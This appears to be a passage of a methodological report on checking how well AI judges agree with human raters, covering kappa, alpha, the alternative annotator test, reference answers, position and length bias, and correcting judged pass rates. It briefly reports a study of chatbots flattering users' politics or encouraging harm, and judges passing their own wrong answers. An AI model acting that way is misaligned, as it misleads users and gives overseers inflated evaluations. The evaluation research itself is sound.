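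Neither correlation measures whether the judge gives the same scores as people. Suppose people give ten answers the scores 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5, and the judge is always one point lower: 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4. Both correlations are 1, even though no score matches. A developer who releases every answer with a score of 3 or higher would release eight of the ten using people's scores, but only five using the judge's.

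Mean absolute error, the average gap between the two scores, reveals the problem at once, since it is one full point. Weighted kappa also takes the size of each gap into account. In its most common version it is

κ_w = 1 − (average squared gap) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

For the ten answers, the average squared gap is 1. Pairing every human score with every judge score gives the chance figure, 3.1, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1/3.1 = 0.68. Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, but its chance figure comes from pooling all the scores, whoever gave them. Alpha works with any number of raters, with missing scores, and with labels or ranks as well as numbers, provided the builder picks a suitable measure of distance.

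| Measure | When it fits | Value for the judge one point too low |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's correlation | Numerical scores, when only relative differences matter | 1.00 |
| Spearman's correlation | When only the order of the answers matters | 1.00 |
| Mean absolute error | When someone will act on the grade, for example at a pass mark | 1 point |
| Weighted kappa | Two raters using the same ordered grades | 0.68 |
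| Krippendorff's alpha | Several raters, not all of whom scored every answer | 0.63 |

Ordinary kappa, which counts every mismatch as equally bad, would be −0.27. The weighted kappa of 0.68 looks respectable even though the judge got every grade wrong. Reporting the average difference with its sign as well (here −1) is safer, because it makes a constant offset easy to spot, and such an offset is often easy to fix.

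Correlation also falls when the human scores cover a narrow range. Suppose a judge is always half a point off, too high as often as too low. If people gave equal numbers of 1s, 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s, the correlation is 0.94. If they gave only 3s and 4s, in equal numbers, it is 0.71, although the judge's errors are the same size. A low correlation on a set of similar answers may therefore be due more to the narrow range of scores than to the judge's errors.

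Pooling different kinds of answers has the opposite effect. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), three raters graded chatbot replies from three simulated settings, including therapy and political questions, for how far the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour or flattered the user's politics. The raters' alpha was between 0.72 and 0.80 within each setting but 0.81 across all the replies, because the pooled scores were more spread out. Even a builder who reports each task separately should give the spread of the human scores next to each correlation.

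### Single answers and rankings of systems

Developers often care more about which of several systems is best than about single answers. A judge can be mediocre at grading answers and still good at ranking systems, because random mistakes average out over many answers. For example, the word-matching metric ROUGE ranked summarizers well despite being mediocre at grading individual summaries.

Suppose people would accept 70% of system A's answers and 50% of system B's. The judge from the 200-answer example, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, would accept 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72% of A's answers and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of B's. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, but A stays ahead, and with enough answers the judge will almost always rank A above B.

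That holds only if the judge makes the same mistakes on both systems. If B writes long, confident answers and the judge accepts 60% of its bad ones instead of 30%, B's pass rate rises to 75% and the judge ranks B first. Scoring more answers would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Anyone ranking systems should therefore check the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system, and compare its ranking with a human one.

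Matching the human ranking of only a few systems is weak evidence that a judge agrees with people. With four systems, a judge that ordered them at random would match the human order one time in 24 on average.

Comparing a judge with a second judge can't replace comparing it with people, either. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Eudaimonia*, ranked 26 language models by how often their replies broke rules against behaviors such as flattery and posing as human. When they replaced the judge with either of two others, the order hardly changed, with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.96. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on one particular judge, but the results would look the same if all three judges shared a blind spot.

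### The human baseline

A kappa of 0.62 may be poor for checking arithmetic but excellent for grading jokes, so a judge's agreement with people is usually compared with a human baseline. This baseline is how much the raters agree with one another on the same answers, calculated with the same measure.

Two raters are enough to calculate human agreement. For *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) themselves labelled 102 pairs of database entries by whether they referred to the same thing, and reached a kappa of 0.902. Their close knowledge of the task helps make the labels accurate, but their kappa probably overstates how well two ordinary raters would agree.

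With three or more raters, it becomes tempting to compare the judge with their average score, which is more reliable than any single rater's. But the raters' agreement with one another is then the wrong baseline. To see why, suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus a random error, that quality and error vary equally, and that the judge makes errors exactly as large as a rater's. With three raters, the expected correlations are:

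| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One rater with another | 0.50 |
| The judge with the average of all three raters | 0.61 |
| A rater with the average of all three, including that rater's own score | 0.82 |
| The judge, or a held-out rater, with the average of the other two | 0.58 |

The judge is exactly as good as a rater. It looks better than people if the builder compares its 0.61 with 0.50, and much worse if the builder uses 0.82 instead. Only the last row is a fair comparison, because it compares the judge and the rater with the average of the same two people, and neither contributed to that average.

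Eshuijs and colleagues used this held-out comparison on 150 chatbot replies. They left out each of their three raters in turn and compared both that rater and the judge with the average of the other two. The judge's Spearman correlation was 0.831, against 0.822 for a held-out rater, and its alpha was 0.786, against 0.807. In one setting, where users asked for advice about something harmful, the judge ranked the replies better than a held-out rater did (0.849 against 0.806), but its alpha was far lower (0.640 against 0.796). It rated the harmfulness of these replies at 2.5 on average on the five-point scale, while the raters gave 3.3. Eshuijs and colleagues concluded that they could use the judge to track changes during training but not to say how harmful a reply was. The raters were again the authors, and each setting had only 50 replies, so the exact figures are uncertain.

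A judge can exceed the human baseline, which is the rate at which raters agree with each other. Suppose each rater gives the right pass-or-fail label 90% of the time and the raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters then agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of answers, while a judge that was always right would agree with each of them on 90%. But a judge that had learned a mistake the raters share, such as favoring long answers, would also exceed the baseline, so the builder cannot tell from the agreement rate alone whether the judge is accurate or shares the raters' mistakes.

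### Ties and sampling error

When raters compare pairs, how the benchmark's builder counts ties can change the agreement rate more than the choice of judge does. Suppose people call 20 of 100 pairs a tie, and a judge that always picks a winner matches them on 64 of the other 80. Agreement is 0.80 if the builder drops the ties and 0.64 if the builder keeps them as a third label. Either rule can be reasonable, but the builder has to apply the same one to the human baseline.

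Every figure also depends on which answers happened to be in the sample. For a share p of n answers, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 √[p(1 − p)/n]

In the 200-answer example, this gives an interval of 0.77 to 0.87 for raw agreement. Specificity is calculated from only the 80 answers that people rejected, so its interval is wider, from 0.60 to 0.80, and narrowing it would require more rejected answers.

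For kappa, the standard large-sample formula gives an interval of about 0.50 to 0.73. A bootstrap gives similar results and works for almost any measure. The builder draws 200 answers at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates kappa. The interval is the middle 95% of the results after a thousand rounds. Each draw should take an answer together with all its scores, because three scores for the same answer are not independent evidence about the judge. To compare two judges, the builder should use the same draws for both and calculate an interval for the difference between them. This is more precise than checking whether two separate intervals overlap, because both judges are compared on the same easy and hard answers.

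These intervals estimate how much the result would vary if the same raters scored different answers. With only three raters, the builder can do little to estimate how much the result would have changed with a different three.

### The alternative annotator test

Even with a baseline and an interval, the builder still has to decide how close to people is close enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that there is no accepted pass mark for kappa or correlation, and propose a test that ends in a yes or no. At least three raters and the judge score the same answers, usually 50 to 100 of them. The builder then follows four steps:

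1. **Leave out one rater.** For each answer, measure how well the judge matches the remaining raters, and how well the left-out rater does. For labels, the measure is the share of the remaining raters who chose the same label. For grades, whoever is closer to the remaining raters' average matches better.

2. **Count the results.** Let ρ_judge be the share of answers on which the judge does at least as well as the left-out rater, and ρ_rater the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. A tie counts towards both.

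3. **Test the difference.** Use a one-sided t-test to check whether ρ_judge is greater than ρ_rater − ε. The number ε is an allowance for the fact that the judge is cheaper and faster than a person.

4. **Repeat for every rater.** Correct the results for having run several tests, then calculate the winning rate, the share of raters against whom the judge succeeded. The judge passes if the winning rate is at least 0.5, which with three raters means beating two of them.

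*Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports a check of typical size, with three graduate students as raters and two sets of 74 and 72 questions.

Suppose the judge matches the remaining raters better than the left-out rater does on 15 of 100 answers, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. Then ρ_judge is 0.80 and ρ_rater is 0.85, so the judge is slightly worse. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. With an allowance of 0.2, the t-statistic is (0.05 − 0.2)/0.059 = −2.5 and the judge succeeds against this rater even after the correction, but with 0.1 the statistic is −0.8 and the judge fails.

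Passing therefore means that a judge is not much worse than a rater, a weaker claim than the "better alternative" to people that Calderon and colleagues set out to establish. The allowance largely decides the outcome: when they tried different values on four judges and ten datasets, nearly every judge passed with an allowance above 0.3 and nearly every judge failed with one below 0.05. Using the largest allowance when the raters are experts makes sense for saving money, but experts tend to score the work in which mistakes do the most harm. Calderon and colleagues accept any value with a reasonable justification, which they say should consider how serious mistakes would be. A builder should set the allowance before seeing the results.

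Failing is ambiguous too, because the sample may have been too small. The judge in the example would fail even with an allowance of 0.2 if it had the same proportions of wins, losses and ties on 50 answers and did equally well against all three raters. Calderon and colleagues found that, on most of their datasets, the best judge needed fewer than 100 answers to pass with an allowance of 0.2, and 100 to 150 with an allowance of 0.1. On three datasets it never passed with 0.1, however many answers they used.

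Ties can let a useless judge pass the test. In one well-known set of summaries, the raters' majority score for factual consistency was 5 out of 5 in 89% of cases. A judge that gave every summary a 5 could not lose on those, so it would trail a careful rater by at most 0.11, well within the allowance for experts. Its kappa would be 0, which is a good reason to report kappa alongside the test. Calderon and colleagues recommend weighting each answer by the inverse of how common its majority label is, so that every label counts equally. The other 11% of summaries would then carry at least half the weight, and the same judge could trail by 0.5 or more.

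Weak raters also make the test easy to pass, since a judge has little trouble matching the group better than a careless rater does. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how much the raters agree with one another, and to use a small allowance when that agreement is low.

Each rater must also score at least 30 answers for the t-test to be reliable. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) describes a study in which 288 raters judged only 10 pairs each, too few to test the judge against any single rater. It instead reports the average of ρ_judge over all raters, which Calderon and colleagues call the average advantage probability and recommend for comparing judges with one another. This average is easy to misread because ties count in the judge's favour. In the worked example, the judge has an advantage probability of 0.80 against the rater, although it did better on only 15 answers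 in 100.

### The two steps of *Judge's Verdict*

For NVIDIA's *Judge's Verdict*, Han and colleagues based their test on kappa. In the first step, the judge's scores must have a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average of three raters' scores. The second step compares the judge's kappa with the raters' own:

z = (κ_judge − μ) / σ

Here κ_judge is the average of the judge's kappas with each of the three raters, μ is the average of the raters' kappas with one another, and σ is the standard deviation of those human kappas. Han and colleagues call a judge "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if z is above 1, which means the judge agrees with the raters more than the raters agree with one another. They leave open whether a super-consistent judge is more reliable than a person or is ignoring real ambiguities.

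The correlation step did not change the outcome. It removed 18 of the 54 judges, but all 18 had z-scores below −2 and would have failed the second step anyway. The result therefore depends only on the second step, which has serious problems.

Three raters form only three pairs, so σ comes from three numbers. Even if these were independent and normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation would run from about half the measured value to more than six times that value. They aren't independent, because each rater belongs to two of the pairs. Scoring more answers would not add pairs, but using six raters would give 15. Han and colleagues also divide by three when they calculate σ, although the usual formula for a small sample divides by two. The usual formula would shrink every z-score by 18% and reclassify one of the four super-consistent judges as human-like.

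Another flaw of a test built on σ is that a careless rater makes it easier to pass. The three kappas spread out, σ grows, and more judges fall within the human-like range. If all three raters are equally careful, σ is close to zero and almost every judge fails.

The published figures are also inconsistent. Han and colleagues give the raters' average kappa as 0.801 and write that the human-like judges had kappas from 0.781 to 0.816, but in their results table those judges range from 0.753 to 0.806. The z-scores in the table cross zero at a kappa of about 0.78, but the formula puts the crossing at 0.801. One judge with a kappa of 0.790, below the human average, has a z-score of 0.31, when the formula would make it negative. Two judges with nearly equal kappas, 0.730 and 0.728, have z-scores of −2.73 and −1.55. Han and colleagues say that the human figures change depending on which judge joins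 the group, which could explain the differences. But the formula they print uses only the pairs of people, and those stay the same whichever judge is added.

The z-scores in the table imply a σ of about 0.025. With that σ and the stated average of 0.801, a judge would need a kappa of at least 0.776 to count as human-like. Only 13 of the 27 judges that passed reach this, and none would be super-consistent. The number that pass also depends on the cutoff. Han and colleagues count 18 passing judges if the lower limit is −0.5 and 33 if it is −1.96, the conventional limit in statistics. The next section draws on the kappas themselves, which don't depend on σ and are more informative than the labels.

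Adding a judge to a group of raters can work without σ. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a bootstrap that resamples the answers and draws several human scores for each one. It then replaces one of those scores with the judge's and compares agreement within the mixed group with agreement within the all-human group. The judge passes unless the mixed group's agreement is lower by more than a set margin. Because the method doesn't test raters one by one, different people can score different answers, as they do in most large projects. About 100 answers were often enough in the paper's evaluations. The builder still has to choose the margin and, as with the cost allowance, should do so in advance.

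## How well judges have agreed with people so far

Some judges agree with people as closely as people agree with one another, while others agree with them less than chance. Much of the difference comes from the task. Most of the studies below tested models that developers have since replaced, and even the newest judges, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4-mini, date from the first half of 2026. The figures are therefore a better guide to which tasks are hard to judge than to how good the best current judge is.

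### GPT-4 on MT-Bench

MT-Bench, published in 2023, has 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, choose the better of two answers or call a tie. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted conflicting verdicts as a tie. The agreement rates for the first part of each question were:

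| | Ties included | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Chance | 33% | 50% |

GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with one another. But on the second part of the questions, with ties included, people agreed with one another 67% of the time and with GPT-4 66% of the time. GPT-4's 85% agreement with people covers only the 859 of 1,343 votes in which both GPT-4 and the rater picked a clear winner. The remaining votes are probably on the pairs that are hardest to judge.

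Leaving out ties can make a weak judge look almost as good as a strong one. Zheng and colleagues also compared judges with about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors choose between two anonymous models' answers. Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with the visitors 87% of the time, Claude-v1 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. With ties included, agreement fell to 64%, 53% and 54%. The weaker judges more often changed their verdict when the answers swapped places, so more of their verdicts counted as ties and were left out of the first comparison.

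When raters disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its judgement. The raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. The researchers take this as a sign that GPT-4 can help people judge better, but it could equally mean that people defer to confident explanations. Telling the two apart would require showing raters an equally fluent argument for the worse answer.

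### Large differences between tasks

A single agreement rate for a mixed set of questions hides how much judges vary from task to task. To measure this, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, assembled JUDGE-BENCH from 20 existing datasets with over 70,000 human-scored items. They tested 11 models current in 2024, using the raters' original instructions as the prompt wherever these had survived. The results for GPT-4o, one of the strongest, include:

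| What people judged | Measure | GPT-4o | Human upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer follows an instruction | Kappa | 0.84 | Not available |
| Steps in solving school mathematics problems | Spearman | 0.82 | Not available |
| Quality of recipes | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Whether a summary is factually consistent | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Chinese–English translations from 2020 | Spearman | 0.54 | 0.62 |
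| Replies in conversations on set topics | Kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o's average kappa was 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.32, so the average is a poor predictor of how it will do on a new task. No model was best at everything. On summary quality, the open model Mixtral-8x22B had a correlation of 0.54 with people, compared with 0.35 for GPT-4o. Bavaresco and colleagues also tried having the models reason before answering, adding examples and rewording the prompts, but none of these helped consistently.

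The human upper bound compares one rater with all the raters' combined score, apparently including that rater's own. As the previous section explained, this overstates how well people agree, so a judge slightly below the bound may be as good as a person. The gap between 0.05 and 0.58 is too large to explain this way.

Some of the low figures also reflect refusals. When a model didn't return one of the permitted grades, the researchers substituted a random one, which pulls agreement towards zero. On a set of medical safety questions, many models wrote explanations instead of grading, and GPT-4o's kappa was 0.01. But random grades can't account for the −0.24 on chatbot safety. The six models with the fewest invalid answers all scored below zero on that dataset. This is unusual enough to justify checking whether people and models understood the labels the same way.

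On graded tasks, every model agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up, while experts apply stricter criteria, but they call this speculative. The gap may instead arise because the expert datasets contain harder tasks.

### Reference answers

Judges did much better in NVIDIA's *Judge's Verdict* (Han et al.), where they compared answers with a reference and half of the 54 judges passed. A judge's size was a poor guide to its performance. Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, had a kappa of 0.812 with the human raters, while Llama 3.1, with 405 billion, had 0.790. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and GPT-4o both had a correlation of 0.818 with the average human score. A developer with good reference answers may therefore not need an expensive judge.

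Every judge in that benchmark had the correct answer in its prompt, so the results don't show how the judges would have done without it. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues tested this in *No Free Labels* (2025). Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, for example on how a telephone lease affects a company's accounts. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and had six models answer all 200. Three people marked each of the 1,200 answers against a reference answer and failed any answer with an error. The marked answers form the VERDICTS dataset.

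Five of the six models then served as judges. In one test, they had to pick the right answer from pairs in which people had passed one answer and failed the other. The table gives the kappas for three of the judges, separating the questions that each had answered correctly itself from those it had not:

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Judge's own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
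| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, the judges were far less reliable on questions they couldn't answer. Having a judge write its own reference helped when it could answer the question, but otherwise made its judgments slightly worse, because the reference contained its mistake. A correct reference restored most of the lost agreement. The same was true when judges marked answers one at a time. On questions GPT-4o couldn't answer, its kappa rose from 0.16 without a reference to 0.81 with a human reference.

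This also makes sense of an earlier result from MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to ten mathematics questions in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem before grading cut this to 6. Having it solve the problem separately and adding that solution to the prompt as a reference cut it to 3. GPT-4 could solve such problems on its own, but the wrong answers had misled it. Using the judge's own solution wouldn't make up for knowledge that the judge lacks.

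Judges can agree with people less when given a wrong reference than when given none. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed as correct, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with references into which the researchers had inserted errors. Such errors also occur by accident. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed 40 MT-Bench references written by GPT-4 and found that 15 had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning.

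Given the 0.61 result, people may be able to save work by checking a model's answers instead of writing their own. Writing and verifying each finance question and its answer took about an hour. But this only works for questions that some model answers correctly, so people still have to write the reference answers for the hardest ones.

Agreement in ordinary use would probably be lower than in VERDICTS. The researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the raters reached no clear verdict, and the raters and judges worked from the same reference.

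A judge without a reference answer can look up the facts. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* They had GPT-4o compare pairs of long factual answers, one of which contained planted errors. A tool split each answer into separate claims and checked them by web search. When simply told to choose the better text, GPT-4o was right 63% of the time without the tool and 81% with it. With a longer prompt that also had GPT-4o write its own answer for comparison, it was right 78% of the time without the tool and 80% with it, so a better prompt alone gave most of the improvement. Three non-expert raters averaged only 77% when they didn't call a tie, so their labels would have been a poor standard for testing these judges.

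### Local knowledge and panels of judges

Some judgements depend on facts that are hard to put in a reference answer. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) compared how five AI judges and six clinicians rated responses to questions from Rwandan health workers. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on only 4 of 11 criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient and GPT-5 too harsh.

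The clinicians' scores appear to come from *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, an earlier comparison of models with local clinicians. Its six raters were senior doctors recruited by the Director of Clinical Services at Butaro District Hospital. They evaluated 416 answers in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda, a total of 524, although the study reports 506. They were paid about $9 per answer, which is one reason a developer would want to use an AI judge instead.

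A likely reason for the poor match is that the judges lacked local knowledge. The quality of advice can depend on which drugs a clinic stocks or how far away the nearest hospital is, and a judge that sees only the question and the answer may not have that information. Some of the failures could also come from judges scoring too harshly or too leniently, even if they ranked the answers much as the clinicians did.

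Williams and colleagues also combined judges into panels, which they call juries, to balance lenient judges against harsh ones. This improved agreement on only one more criterion. A panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each get 20% of pass-or-fail labels wrong. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong on about 10% of answers, but if all three are wrong on the same answers, the vote is still wrong on 20%. If a judge's scores are too high or too low by a constant amount, the developer can subtract that offset without using a panel.

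Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested AI judges on summaries of patients' records. According to *LLM judges align with clinicians on clinical summaries*, a news report on the study, several models working together varied in much the same way as human reviewers but did no better than the best single judge.

### Human-written and model-written answers

In JUDGE-BENCH, every judge model agreed with people more on human-written text than on model-written text, which is what judges mostly grade. The comparison is hard to interpret because the two kinds of text came largely from different tasks.

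Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) compared AI judges with human graders on the same tasks in *BenGER*, a benchmark for German law. For each of 15 exam cases, they selected one solution by a person working without AI, one by a person using AI, and one by a model. Three graders from a pool of five reviewed each solution blind, and the person who had written the case added a fourth review, for a total of 180 reviews of 45 solutions. The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scored the solutions out of 100 with the same rubric and a reference solution.

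The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the average of the three blind reviews, and its kappa for pass or fail was 0.60. On a typical solution, its score was 10.8 points from the reviewers' average, while the highest and lowest of the three reviews were on average 23.9 points apart. If the reviewers' errors follow a normal distribution, a spread that wide means a fourth, equally good reviewer would typically be about 13 points from the average of the other three. By this measure, the judge was at least as close as another reviewer would have been.

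The correlation was 0.76 on the human-written solutions and 0.64 on the model-written ones. Models wrote only 15 of the solutions, so the 95% confidence interval for the 0.64 runs from about 0.2 to 0.87, and the difference could be due to chance. The models' solutions may also have varied less in quality, which by itself would lower the correlation.

The alternative annotator test gave a similar result. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded against three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions, enough to pass, and against none on model-written ones. But with 15 solutions and three blind reviews of each, each reviewer covered only about nine solutions, and the test calls for at least 30. Nagl and colleagues note that all six judges they tried did worse on the model-written solutions, so a quirk of one judge is a less likely explanation. However, all six were compared with the same small set of reviews,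 so if those reviews were unusual, they could have affected every judge's result.

Nagl and colleagues also checked whether having a reference solution had led the judge to reward similar wording. It had not, and the judge gave solutions that shared many words with the reference slightly less credit than the reviewers did.

### Order of presentation

AI judges often change their preference when two answers are swapped, even though the order shouldn't matter. Zheng and colleagues tested this on pairs of similar answers, both written by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for only 24%. In 75% of cases, Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first. The label "Assistant A" was part of the problem, since renaming the assistants raised Claude-v1's consistency to 56%. The pairs were deliberately hard, and even people couldn't tell the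 answers apart in some of them, so the judges would probably be more consistent on ordinary pairs.

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdicts differ. This removes the advantage of coming first, but it doesn't show which answer in those pairs is better. With GPT-4 as the judge, 35% of the pairs would become ties for this reason. Showing each pair only once, in random order, halves the number of judgements. Over a large benchmark the advantage then evens out between systems, although the verdict on any one pair may still depend on the order.

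Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5%, but made each call four times as expensive. Zheng and colleagues didn't adopt the longer prompt as their default, partly because a consistent judge can still be wrong.

### Length and style

To separate length from content, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then inserted the new version before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did in two. GPT-4's result is encouraging, but blatant repetition is easy to spot, so a judge that passes this test could still favour an answer padded with new but irrelevant material.

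Other superficial qualities can also mislead judges. One dataset in JUDGE-BENCH includes pairs designed so that the answer that ignores the instruction looks more appealing. GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.84 on ordinary pairs to 0.58 on these, and the smaller Mixtral-8x7B's fell from 0.54 to 0.06.

Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct a judge's preference for long ones, because a long answer is just as long in second place. Using a panel of judges doesn't help either if they all share the preference. Comparing the judge with people won't reveal the preference if the raters have it too, which is another reason to include pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

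### A judge's own answers

On MT-Bench, GPT-4's own answers won about 10 percentage points more often when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were. For Claude-v1, the difference was 25 points. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, so Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to say whether judges favour their own answers. A judge might also favour its own answers only because it favours the style they are written in.

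VERDICTS provides firmer evidence, because people had already marked each answer as right or wrong. Krumdick and colleagues found that, on average, judges passed a wrong answer more often when they had written it themselves. The gap was especially large when the judge had no reference or used its own, and smaller when it had a human reference.

A judge doesn't need to recognize its own writing for this to happen. A model that makes a mistake when answering a question is likely to make it again when marking the answer. Using a judge from another company therefore helps only when that model doesn't make the same mistake. Swapping the order of the answers has no effect on the problem.

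### When agreement is high and when it is low

Agreement tends to be high when the judge has everything it needs to check the answer. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, a preprint by Croxford and colleagues, OpenAI's o3-mini scored clinical summaries with a previously validated rubric. Its scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with those of human evaluators and a median difference of zero, and each evaluation took 22 seconds. Judges did far worse on the Rwandan health workers' questions, which were also medical. A judge can check a summary against the patient's record, but may have no way to check whether advice suits a particular clinic.

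Agreement also depends on the criterion. In the German law study, agreement was highest on criteria with a clear structure, such as whether a solution identified the legal issues, and lowest on presentation and form. In JUDGE-BENCH, every model agreed poorly with people on how engaging a text was. A judge that does well on accuracy therefore still needs to be tested on tone.

Agreement also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. On MT-Bench, leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the two models were of similar quality, and nearly 100% of the time when one was much better. A developer checking whether a new version of a model improves on the last is usually comparing answers of similar quality. An agreement rate from a benchmark that mixes strong and weak models will make the judge look more reliable for this purpose than it is, so the developer should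 measure agreement on pairs of answers from the two versions.

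## Correcting a judge's results with a small set of human labels

Developers often use a judge to estimate what share of a model's answers people would accept, but the judge's pass rate is a biased estimate. In the 200-answer example, where the judge had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, it accepted 66% of the answers and people accepted 60%. This gap changes with the quality of the answers, so subtracting 6 points from every later result would not correct the bias.

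### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Let θ be the share of answers that people would accept, s₁ the judge's sensitivity and s₀ its specificity. The judge accepts most of the good answers and some of the bad ones, so its pass rate is

p = s₁θ + (1 − s₀)(1 − θ)

For the example judge, p = 0.3 + 0.6θ. A model with a true rate of 30% gets 48%, one with 70% gets 72%, and one with 90% gets 84%. The judge overstates the rate below 75% and understates it above. Solving for θ gives

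true rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. If the example judge accepts 48% of 10,000 new answers, the true rate is (0.48 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.18/0.6 = 30%. If it accepts 72%, the true rate is 0.42/0.6 = 70%.

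The denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts good and bad answers equally often. When it is close to 0, small errors in the other numbers become large errors in the result. The formula can also give impossible values, such as a corrected rate of −8% if the example judge accepted 25% of a new set. Researchers usually report 0 in such cases, but a clearly negative result suggests that the error rates have changed, since this judge should accept about 30% of answers even when all of them are bad.

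### Uncertainty in the corrected rate

The builder only has estimates of sensitivity and specificity, from a calibration set that both people and the judge have scored. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + θ²s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] / (s₀ + s₁ − 1)²

where n is the number of new answers the judge scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of calibration answers that people rejected and accepted. For the 48% result, with 80 rejected and 120 accepted calibration answers, the terms in the numerator are:

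| Source of uncertainty | Value |
|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate on 10,000 answers | 0.00002 |
| Specificity, from 80 rejected answers | 0.00129 |
| Sensitivity, from 120 accepted answers | 0.00007 |

The variance terms add up to 0.00138. Dividing by 0.6² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.062, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 42%. Running the judge on a million answers would still give about the same interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human labels. Four times as many human labels would narrow it to 24% to 36%.

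For small calibration sets, Lee and colleagues recommend a slightly different interval. It adds one right and one wrong verdict to the counts behind each error rate, makes a similar adjustment to the judge's pass rate, and shifts the interval's centre. In the example, it gives 16% to 41%. They tested it in simulations with the same sensitivity and specificity as the example judge, 1,000 judged answers and 200 calibration answers. The interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whatever that rate was, while an interval around the judge's raw rate almost never contained it.

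The intervals can still be too wide to be useful. When Lee and colleagues estimated the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes for calibration, the intervals averaged 18 to 27 points wide.

### Dividing the labels between good and bad answers

The table suggests spending more of the labels on bad answers. When sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1, Lee and colleagues show that the interval is shortest if

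m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) √[(1 − s₀)/(1 − s₁)]

They propose estimating the two error rates from a small pilot, for example ten good and ten bad answers, and dividing the remaining labels by this rule. In the example, the ratio is 1.88, so 200 labels would cover about 130 bad answers and 70 good ones. This split narrows the interval from 18–42% to 20–40%. The example judge's specificity isn't close to 1, so the best split is actually 156 bad answers to 44 good ones, but using it improves the interval by less than a percentage point.

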